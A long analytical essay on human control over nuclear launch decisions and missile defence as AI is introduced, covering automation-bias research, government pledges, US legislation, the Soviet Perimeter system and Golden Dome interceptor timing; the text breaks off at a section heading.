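Training is the remedy with the best direct evidence, although its benefits are limited. Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment with 144 students, who did the flight task alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, a second learned that they must, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, these groups followed 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of the six wrong instructions. Only the third group's drop was statistically significant, and that group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors.

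Half the participants saw the reminder "Verify" with every instruction, but they made as many errors as the rest. Telling professional pilots that they would be held accountable did not help either. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Making an officer sign for a decision therefore seems unlikely to make the officer check it.

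A second person didn't help either, as participants followed about 54% of the wrong instructions whether they worked alone or in pairs. If two people made mistakes independently and either could stop a wrong response, pairs should have followed only about 29% (0.54 × 0.54). But the partners watched the same screen, received the same instructions and could leave the checking to each other, and one of them also had arithmetic problems to solve. In what appears to be the published version of this study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs were also no better than individuals at noticing events the aid had missed.

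These experiments didn't test a truly independent assessment, in which the second person has different data and answers before hearing the first person's answer, so they are poor evidence against it. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that it can work, because officers with data straight from the sensors could see that the computer was wrong.

Students in the written scenarios sensibly followed the more reliable source when they were shown how reliable the aid was. The West Point cadets also took reliability into account, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when they heard that it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Uncertainty information may therefore be useful mainly to people who have learned how to use it. It also has to be accurate, and nobody can check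 the accuracy of a stated chance of nuclear attack.

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, and participants followed bad advice far less often than the 65% in Skitka's flight task. That comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were completely different and no group in the aircraft experiments saw the AI's answer first. The pathologists' results show that people who have committed to a wrong answer may stick to it even when the machine is right. On the Vincennes, where the crew had already formed a false picture of the aircraft, this rule might have made matters worse.

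### A president with one decision to make

The participants in these experiments had advantages that a president would lack. Skitka's students had practised the task and had gauges they knew to be accurate. The aircraft spotters learned from feedback in their practice rounds. A president would face a real nuclear warning for the first time, with no chance to learn how often the software was wrong and nobody to correct a first mistake before it had consequences, so the percentages from the experiments can't be applied to that decision.

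It is not even clear whether decision-makers under time pressure would trust an AI too much or too little. Short deadlines seem to increase reliance on an aid, but Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research found people more wary of algorithms when the stakes were high. A president might accept a polished AI assessment because there was no time to question it, or reject a correct one because starting a nuclear war on the basis of a computer's output seemed unthinkable. Petrov's doubts about a computer's warning were fortunate, but an equally sceptical officer could dismiss a warning of a real attack.

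The president may never deal with the AI directly. Warning officers would use it first, and the head of STRATCOM would then summarise the situation for the president in about a minute. If automation bias led an officer to accept the AI's conclusion, the president could hear it as a confident human judgement, with no sign that it came from a machine. If software also wrote the summary, it could omit evidence against an attack, such as radars not having detected anything when they should have. Even a careful president couldn't catch that omission without instrument data to check the summary against. Requiring the president's approval for a launch would not supply the missing evidence.

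Remedies for automation bias therefore carry over best to the people who prepare the president's briefing. They can practise hundreds of times, including in exercises where the AI is set up to give wrong answers, and instructors can show them their mistakes afterwards. Their briefing could state separately what each sensor has detected, what the AI concludes and whether any officer disagrees. A small team could also assess the raw sensor data without seeing the AI's answer. If it worked at the same time as the main team, it needn't reduce the president's time to decide, though a disagreement between the teams would take time to explain. Nobody has published a test of this arrangement with real warning officers under a realistic deadline, although it would be far easier to run than an experiment on presidents.

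## What human control over nuclear weapons means

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but "control" can mean either formal control, where a launch requires a person's approval, or effective control, where that person could also realistically have decided otherwise. Effective control requires enough time to think, some information that doesn't depend on the software recommending the launch, and a real option to refuse. An officer who has ten seconds to approve whatever appears on a screen has only formal control.

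Governments can promise formal control easily, and an inspector could confirm it by reading the launch procedures. Effective control is a matter of degree and depends on how people behave on the day. Exercises could still measure some of it. If the software sometimes gave wrong advice on purpose, instructors could count how often the team accepted good and bad advice:

*effective control = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted*

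A team's score is the percentage of right advice it accepts minus the percentage of wrong advice it accepts. A team that accepts 90% of both scores zero, because its answer doesn't depend on whether the software is right. In Skitka's flight experiment, students had complete formal control throughout. They responded correctly to 94% of the events the aid handled properly but also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, which gives a score of 29 percentage points.

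### One option on the screen

Suppose software compares dozens of strike plans and shows the president only the one it ranks highest, to approve or reject. The president has formal control, but the software has already eliminated every other plan. A president who rejects the remaining one may have four minutes left and no alternative to consider.

The present system also limits the president's choices, since officers prepare the "black book" of strike plans in advance. But people had months to debate those plans, lawyers reviewed them, and an officer on the call can explain what each one is for. If software wrote and ranked the plans during the attack, perhaps nobody on the call would know why one plan ranked above the others.

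Two changes to the screen would help without taking much of the president's time. The screen could always include waiting as an option and list the forces that would probably survive. It could also show at least two strike plans with different aims, rather than two versions of the same attack.

The rule for what happens if the president doesn't answer matters even more. A human is in the loop if no answer means no launch, but only on the loop if the software launches unless somebody objects. Under the second rule, a dropped phone line would lead to a launch.

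### An AI-written threat summary

If AI writes the summary of the threat, it could determine the president's choice by leaving out evidence that no attack is under way. The choice would not look automated, because the president would still have five options and the full seven minutes.

Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* that having a human in the loop is not enough. Dean thinks the important question is how much AI will influence the human's decision. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, warns of the loss of "effective human control" in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball adds that faster operations could weaken oversight of both a nuclear decision and the plans behind it.

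Presidents have always relied on summaries that other people wrote. No president is going to study radar tracks, and a tired officer can leave out an important fact as easily as a program can. So it seems that effective control can't require the president to have independent information. It is more reasonable to require that someone who has seen the sensor data compare it with the summary and be able to object during the call. Without that check, the president controls only the last step, but with it, an AI-written summary is compatible with effective control.

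The head of STRATCOM said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large amounts of data. This doesn't show that AI writes nuclear warning summaries, because the command also analyses other data. But software that sorts the data behind a summary affects what goes into it, even if an officer writes every word.

### Authority delegated in advance

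A leader can also make the decision before any attack. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach the president. The British prime minister's sealed letters to submarine commanders serve a similar purpose. In both cases a human gives the approval, but possibly years in advance and without knowing how the war will start.

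Giving the authority to a person is very different from giving it to a machine. A submarine captain whose government has been destroyed may have days to think, and can refuse to fire. A captain who has lost contact with headquarters may know very little about what has happened, but a person still judges the situation when it arises.

A machine with delegated authority fires when its conditions are met. The human who chose those conditions approved a general rule, while a human in the loop has to approve the specific action. Defenders of delegation could say that choosing the conditions keeps a human in control, but the person choosing them can't foresee every case the rule will cover. For example, a rule might order an attack on Russia if a nuclear weapon explodes in Washington and the government stops answering. A terrorist bomb, an accident or an attack by North Korea would meet both conditions,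 but an officer would at least ask who was responsible.

Delegating launch authority therefore allows effective control only if a person examines the circumstances before firing. The leader should also be able to withdraw that authority while communications work.

### What governments have promised

The main commitments use similar language but cover different parts of the process.

| Date | Who made it | What people must control |
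|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| 2022 | United Kingdom and France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out national decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly (a demand, not a pledge) | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them |
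| February 2026 | Pentagon | Decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons |

The 2022 American wording comes from that year's Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. The three allies also made a nearly identical pledge in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the resolution in the table, quotes the British and French version and describes it as "long-standing policy".

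The most important word in the 2022 pledges is "informing", because it extends human control to the information on which a leader decides. An assessment of whether an attack is real surely counts as critical. A government that let software write and send this assessment without human involvement would break its pledge, even if the leader then decided freely. However, the pledges don't define "critical" or specify how closely a person has to be involved. It might be enough for an officer to glance at the AI's summary before forwarding it.

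The affirmation Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made on 16 November 2024 covers much less. It commits both countries to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". AI could still detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, provided that a person made the final choice. The affirmation also included no way to check whether either side was keeping it. It is still useful that two rivals publicly agreed on a minimum, especially as China publishes so little about its nuclear command system.

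In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an unnamed senior Pentagon official said it "remains" policy to have a human in the loop on all decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. The official also said the Pentagon was not considering any policy to give those decisions to AI. The Inquirer treats this as a promise to maintain the earlier pledge, which is probably what the official meant. Taken literally, though, the statement covers only the decision itself and leaves out the 2022 commitment about informing that decision.

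The phrase "in the loop" can also cover less human control than it suggests. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says that under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports a Congressional Research Service analyst's explanation that this doesn't require manual control. A person can assess an area, decide to deploy a weapon there and then let it operate by itself. If the Pentagon counts this as having a human in the loop, the phrase is less reassuring when an official applies it to nuclear weapons.

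### Why nuclear states didn't support the UN resolution

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel), and the others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states (China, India and Pakistan) abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

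The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to explain how they will carry out the policies, as far as security allows.

Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quotes their own policy, and the United States and China did not support it even though it quotes their joint affirmation. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the countries' reasons. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems, and China abstained for a similar reason. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among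 themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems and overlooked differences in how countries run those systems and what they disclose about them.

Western states are right that the resolution mentions possible benefits of AI for verifying disarmament but none for nuclear command, such as detecting a faulty sensor. This is a rather weak reason to vote no, though, because the resolution doesn't ban any of those uses. It only requires humans to control and oversee the systems that include them.

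The scope of that requirement may have been a bigger obstacle, since it called for human control over the entire command system and not just the decision to launch. A government that wanted software to block hackers automatically might wonder whether that would comply. RSIS suspects that the nuclear states also wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

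American officials also worried that a separate resolution, on military AI in general, could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, but its position changed under the new administration.

None of these explanations supports letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France voted no and China abstained, but Britain and France have made a broader promise in their own policies than China made in its affirmation with the United States. The votes show that nuclear states prefer promises they can interpret for themselves. RSIS notes that there is still no agreed definition of human control or oversight. Publishing the details the resolution requests, such as who checks an AI assessment and with what data,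 would reveal far more than another general promise.

### What US law requires

American law on the subject comes mostly from the defence authorisation act that Congress passes each year. The act for fiscal year 2025 included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This principle protects the steps after the president's decision, such as checking the codes and turning the keys, but does much less to protect the quality of the information the president receives.

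In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A group of Democrats and one Republican had sought such a ban in 2023. The new version was mostly the work of two senior Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the bill.

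Formal control is currently a policy, which a president can change, and the ban would make it law. But the ban would mostly not address effective control. AI could still write the threat summary or put a single recommended plan on the president's screen, because a human would decide whether to launch. The committee also left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June.

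A ban on AI alone could also fail to cover some automatic launch systems. A system following simple rules could fire missiles in response to sensor readings without machine learning, and RSIS, for example, does not count such rule-based systems as AI. Liang describes the Senate language as covering autonomy as well as AI, which would help close this gap. If Congress wants a human to approve every launch, the most reliable wording would require that approval directly, whatever technology the military uses.

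The committee wrote much more about human control over other weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous system, intervene, stop it, and take manual control if it failed. They would also receive enough data to monitor it, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. These requirements come much closer to effective control than the nuclear ban does. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

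The House's less strict draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would preserve "existing human command responsibility" for the use of force. The Pentagon would need procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping an attack. This is sensible, but a person can be responsible for an attack without having control over it. For example, a military court could hold an officer responsible for approving a bad strike even if the officer had no practical way to question the computer's advice.

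The committee's draft reached the full Senate on 15 June as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), by 15 October the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate's was still the committee's text. A newer House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. That text was still a bill on that date, so the ban on AI launch decisions was still a proposal and will become law only if the final act includes it.

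### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon is also supposed to be rewriting Directive 3000.09. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

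A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version since. Members of Congress may learn of a new version before the public does, because the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change. The fiscal 2026 act also requires it to notify them of each waiver within 30 days.

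Senator Ruben Gallego is worried about the speed of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up the introduction of weapons, shortened their testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

A looser directive wouldn't cancel the nuclear pledge, which comes from separate policy documents, but it could affect nuclear decisions indirectly. Missile warning and nuclear command share sensors and networks with the rest of the military, and officers who get used to approving a machine's recommendations in conventional war may do the same in nuclear decisions.

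### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

Automatic retaliation is the hardest test of human control, because it is meant to work when the people who should decide are dead. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that it could strike back after an American attack had killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system "semi-autonomous".

By most published accounts, the system worked in stages:

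1. Soviet leaders switched it on during a crisis.
2. Sensors searched for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes and shock waves.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the top leadership.
4. If it had detected explosions and couldn't reach the leaders, it passed launch authority to lower-ranking officers in a protected bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

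Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority, while people still made the decision to launch. It passes the test of formal control but only partly passes the test of effective control. The officers could refuse, and they weren't racing to fire before a warhead landed. But their information would have come mainly from the system that had just given them the authority, and a broken connection to Moscow would have looked much the same to them as the death of the country's leaders.

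Such a system may make nuclear war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Perimeter was also safer in this respect than an automatic system that responds to missile warnings. It required actual explosions, which ruled out false alarms like those caused by the faulty chip in 1980 and the sunlight that fooled Petrov's satellite.

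Requiring two conditions helps only if the same event is unlikely to cause both. Suppose, as an illustration, that on any day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors falsely report explosions, and the same chance that communications fail. If these faults are independent, both happen on about one day in a million. If instead half of the false reports come from an event that also cuts communications, such as a heavy conventional attack on a command centre, both happen on about one day in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The bunker officers are the last people who could notice the mistake, which is a strong reason not to automate the final step.

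### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear deterrence specialists, proposed a US version in War on the Rocks in 2019 and have repeated the argument since. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and that an enemy who realised this might be tempted to strike. Their solution was a system that could detect an attack, select a response that leaders had chosen in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out.

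This goes further than Perimeter because the machine would also take over the step that Soviet designers left to officers. It could respond before any warhead had landed, which brings back the danger of false alarms.

Lowther and McGiffin have a point about speed. In Blair's timeline, launching the silo missiles in sequence takes five minutes after the crews have checked the order. If a submarine missile on a depressed trajectory takes seven minutes to arrive and detection takes one, a fully automatic system would have one minute to assess the attack and start launching (7 − 1 − 5 = 1). No arrangement that includes a conference call and a presidential decision could respond that fast. However, submarine missiles on depressed trajectories are poorly suited to destroying hardened silos, so automation would save the most time in the kind of attack that poses the least threat to the silo missiles.

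In an ICBM attack, where the silos are in real danger, the same calculation leaves 21 minutes (27 − 1 − 5). A system that used only one or two of those minutes would leave radars less time to confirm the warning and a president less time to think.

The false-alarm problem is worse. In the earlier illustrative figures for calm times, about one alarm in eleven would be false even if two fully independent sensors had to agree. A person who receives such a warning can hesitate, phone somebody or notice that the attack makes no sense. An automatic system can respond only to the factors its designers included, and nobody could recall the missiles it launched.

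The need for a dead hand is also doubtful, because submarines at sea could still retaliate. If the links to them are too fragile, strengthening those links would protect the president's ability to decide, whereas a dead hand would replace it. The law already sets out who would take over if an attack killed the president, and better communications would help that person give an order. Even Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019 and strongly supported using AI across the military, made an exception for nuclear command and control.

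Deterrence is the remaining argument in Lowther and McGiffin's case. If an enemy believed that killing the president might prevent retaliation, a machine that would retaliate anyway could remove that reason to attack. But it seems unlikely that an enemy would know about the machine and believe that it worked, yet doubt that the submarines would retaliate, and the argument requires all three.

### Automation as a threat

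An automatic system may be more useful for making threats than for answering an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that nuclear threats usually fail for two reasons. Carrying out a threat against a country that can retaliate would be suicidal, so the threat is hard to believe, and there is a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. A leader who hands the decision to a machine appears to escape both problems, because the machine will carry out the threat regardless of the taboo or the risk of retaliation.

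A survey experiment gave British members of parliament and members of the public a story in which Russia made a nuclear threat over Estonia. The story differed between groups only in whether Russia had automated the threat. Respondents were more willing to believe the threat and to back down when it was automated.

The result is more persuasive than an ordinary opinion poll because the respondents included members of parliament, some of whom might influence such a decision. But respondents learned about the automation from the story, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe Russia. Russia could easily claim that a machine was in charge, but to prove it, Russia might have to show how the system works, which could help an enemy disable it. Russia would also have to convince NATO that Russian leaders couldn't switch the machine off, because otherwise NATO might expect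 them to do so at the last moment. But if they couldn't, a sensor fault or a misunderstanding at the Estonian border could start an unintended nuclear war.

The experiment offers only limited support for an American dead hand. Automation adds most to a threat that is otherwise hard to believe, such as starting a nuclear war over Estonia. A threat to retaliate after a massive nuclear attack is already believable, so a machine would add little to it. Countries that want to defend themselves therefore have less to gain from automatic launch than countries that want to intimidate their neighbours. This gives the United States and its allies a selfish reason to support a rule that a human must approve every launch, since they would give up little and Russia would lose a useful threat. It would be hard for them to argue for that rule after building a dead hand of their own.

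## Shooting down a missile and ordering a nuclear strike

Many objections to a dead hand are weaker when software fires at an incoming missile rather than at the country that launched it. Interception and retaliation start from the same warning, but they are separate decisions, and a mistaken interception usually does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch.

| | Interception | Nuclear retaliation |
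|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds just after launch, or minutes while the warhead is in space | About 7 minutes to launch silo missiles before impact, or days if the president waits |
| Acting on a false alarm | Usually wastes an interceptor, but can kill the crew of an aircraft or spacecraft | Could start a nuclear war |
| Failing to act on a real attack | Could cost a city | Could cost the silo missiles, but submarines could still retaliate |
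| Reversibility | Operators can abort some interceptors in flight | Nobody can recall a launched missile |
| Authority | Military commanders and their crews | The president alone |

A standard rule from decision theory gives the lowest chance of attack at which acting makes sense:

*threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)*

If losing a city is 1,000 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, firing one is justified when the chance of attack exceeds 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. In the earlier example of an alarm in calm times, one alarm meant a 1% chance of attack, which would be enough. If a mistaken nuclear launch is 100 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, launching is justified only when the chance of attack exceeds 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%. Even two fully independent alarms, which meant a 91% chance in the same example, would not be enough.

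These figures are only illustrations, and an interceptor that often misses is worth less. But a country can reasonably let software fire interceptors on evidence far too weak to justify a nuclear strike, provided that a false alarm wastes little more than an interceptor.

### Defences that already fire by themselves

Some missile defences have had automatic modes for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists three American systems that can select and attack targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship. The Navy's Aegis system fires missiles at more distant threats, and the Army's Patriot batteries protect troops and bases on land.

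Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it (human "in the loop"), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (human "on the loop"). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, thinks that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, but that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and quick for a person to control directly.

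Tight human control can make a missile defence useless. After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force required crews to get specific permission before firing, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the requirement effectively put Patriot out of action, although no more missiles came.

Having an operator watch the system may not add much control either. The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" of automated defences, but Hawley says this can mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. Training and procedures matter as much as the machine's settings. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with Aegis, concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

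The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from the usual senior reviews, including those that protect crewed ships and occupied bases from sudden or overwhelming attacks. But the exemption covers only "local defense" against objects, and defending a whole country from orbit would be hard to describe as local. So a fully automatic interceptor in space would probably need senior approval, unless the Pentagon widens the exemption when it revises the directive.

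### Defending the United States against ICBMs

People have a larger role in the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which protects the United States against a small ICBM attack. The system tries to hit warheads while they coast through space. This phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile from North Korea, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Crews therefore have some time to consult.

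Two crews of five soldiers are always on duty, one in Colorado and one at Fort Greely, Alaska. Each can take over if the other fails. Breaking Defense's *Here's how the soldiers assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles* (2022) describes how they work. Some crew members analyse sensor data and suggest courses of action. The crew's director and deputy make decisions and talk to a separate weapons release authority, and other soldiers carry out the launch. The crews follow a "shot doctrine" from Northern Command, the military command that defends the American homeland.

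A set of switches can also block launch signals to the interceptors. The U.S. Army's manual for this mission, *ATP 3-27.3* (2019), describes them as a human-in-the-loop safeguard against accidental launches. A person decides whether to fire but doesn't pick the exact object that the interceptor hits. After the rocket releases the kill vehicle (the part that rams the warhead) in space, the vehicle uses its own sensors and software to tell the warhead from decoys and debris, which no person could do quickly enough.

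The crews spend the first four or five hours of a 12-hour shift on the live consoles, practising against simulated attacks, and can switch to real operations within seconds. This is excellent preparation, but it requires a reliable barrier between simulated and real data, which NORAD's computers lacked in 1979.

### Golden Dome and the cost of 30 seconds

Golden Dome is the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*, leaked plans showed one layer of interceptors in space and three on land. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants operators to choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated". Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that he expects them to choose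 more automation as a battle speeds up.

An adjustable setting is better than Patriot's nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode, but everyone has to know what the setting is. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, a commander ordered the launchers to be ready without realising or remembering that they were in automatic mode, so one fired. Golden Dome would connect many more weapons, which would give crews more chances to make this mistake.

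The space interceptors are still prototypes. Twelve companies are competing to build them, and in August 2026 the companies passed the first of four tests. That test covered designs and components. Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) reports that the Pentagon won't decide on production until the companies pass all four. The Space Force wants an initial capability in 2028, but its competition plan schedules the first actual interceptions for June 2029.

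Some of these interceptors would hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. That phase lasts three to five minutes, but the defence can't use all of it. In the American Physical Society's model, satellites detect a liquid-fuelled North Korean ICBM 45 seconds after launch. Computers need another 20 seconds to calculate where to send an interceptor. The interceptor must reach the missile by second 285, which leaves 220 seconds for its flight. Against a solid-fuelled missile, which burns out sooner, the interceptor would leave at second 45 and have only 120 seconds.

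These figures assume that interceptors fire almost automatically. If someone takes 30 seconds to decide, each interceptor has less time to fly and can protect a smaller area. The defence then needs more interceptors, because the satellites keep moving around the Earth and only a few are close enough at any moment.

| North Korean attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide | Increase |
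|---|---|---|---|
| 4 liquid-fuelled ICBMs | 1,600 | 2,200 | 38% |
| 10 liquid-fuelled ICBMs | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
| 10 solid-fuelled ICBMs | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |

Even these numbers leave out Alaska and much of the northern United States. Against ten liquid-fuelled missiles, the 1,500 extra interceptors would cost roughly $30–50 billion at the society's prices, although cheaper rockets could make that much lower. The Congressional Budget Office assumed 7,800 satellites for an attack by ten ICBMs and estimated that the whole national defence system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Guetlein has told Congress that the Pentagon won't build boost-phase interceptors if they are unaffordable, DefenseScoop reports.

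Human approval is therefore possible in the boost phase, but it is expensive, and 30 seconds might allow only formal control. It seems better for commanders to decide earlier. They could keep automatic firing off in normal times and turn it on only in a crisis, when an alarm is more likely to be real. The boost-phase interceptors would then not fire in a surprise attack, but the later layers of defense could still respond.

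AI could also save some time. The American Physical Society thinks that machine learning and better sensors might speed up the tracking of a missile and the decision to fire, but nobody has measured by how much. If software cut the 20-second calculation to 10 seconds, an officer could have the 10 seconds saved without additional interceptors.

### What a language model could add

A large language model is poorly suited to steering an interceptor or deciding when to fire it. The American Physical Society's design for a space interceptor allows a total delay of less than a tenth of a second in responding to the target's movements. At about 6 kilometres per second, the target covers 600 metres in a tenth of a second. A language model often takes a second or more to write an answer, and the missile travels about 6 kilometres each second. A small model that returned a single word could be much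 faster, but a missile classifier would be better suited to that job.

Errors are a bigger obstacle than speed. A defence system that judged 300 civilian rocket launches a year and got 99% of them right would still attack three of the rockets. Conventional fire-control software can make such mistakes too, and Hawley calls Patriot's automatic logic "brittle" in ambiguous situations. But conventional software's output is consistent enough for engineers to test it on a huge number of simulated attacks. Language models are less consistent, and no published test seems to compare one with fire-control software on real interception data.

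Anthropic has argued that current AI models make too many mistakes to run fully autonomous weapons, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that the company was nevertheless willing to let its models be used for missile defence.

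Language models look much more useful before an attack, when people can check their work, and programming is probably the best use for them. New Pentagon procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A model could write part of the fire-control code, and engineers could spend months testing it before any interceptor used it. The finished program could run quickly and predictably without the language model. A bug could still affect every interceptor at once, so the tests would need to be very good.

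A model could also plausibly help with planning, by suggesting where to station interceptors or writing unusual attack scenarios for the crews who train every day in Colorado and Alaska. During an attack, ordinary optimisation software would be better for matching interceptors to missiles, because the problem is clearly defined in numbers and must be solved very quickly.

Guetlein says the main use of AI in Golden Dome is combining data from different sensors. That doesn't necessarily require a language model, because most of the work is matching tracks from radars and satellites, which specialised programs can do. A language model could help with written information, such as notices of upcoming satellite launches. In 1995 Norway's notice never reached the Russian radar crew. Software that found such notices and sent them to the right people the day before a launch might prevent a similar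 alarm.

### "Because it's in space"

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. According to SecurityWeek, he thought an autonomous response would be low risk "because it's in space" and the target would be an incoming weapon.

Patriot's history gives this argument some support. Its automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once its crew gave permission, Safeguard's computer mostly ran the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because there is less clutter at that height and targets are much harder to confuse than in the lower atmosphere, where Patriot operates. The wreckage of a warhead hit in space is also far less likely to hurt anyone than a missile fired near an airport.

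But much of the interception may happen in the atmosphere rather than in space. A hypersonic glider spends most of its flight in the upper atmosphere, and some of the planned interceptors would hit missiles shortly after launch, before they left the atmosphere. Civilian rockets, some carrying astronauts, may also be in the sky during this boost phase.

A satellite launch is the most obvious hard case. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command says American crews treat any foreign launch as a possible threat until they know where it is going. But an automatic boost-phase system would have to fire 45 to 65 seconds after launch, possibly before the rocket's destination is known. The American Physical Society warns that taking longer to identify the missile or rule out a trick would require still more interceptors.

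The risk of shooting down a crewed rocket also weakens the case for automatic firing. If that mistake were 100 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the chance of a real attack needed to justify firing would rise from 0.1% to about 9% (100 ÷ 1,100). A single alarm in calm times, with its 1% chance of a real attack, would no longer justify firing. A list of announced launches would help, but the system couldn't ignore every rocket on it, because an enemy could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead.

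An interceptor sent after a missile that doesn't exist can find another target. In 2003 a Patriot missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that was only a false track, found a US Navy jet. This is less likely in space, which is emptier, but an interceptor's sensors can't be relied on to correct the original mistake.

### When an interception affects a nuclear decision

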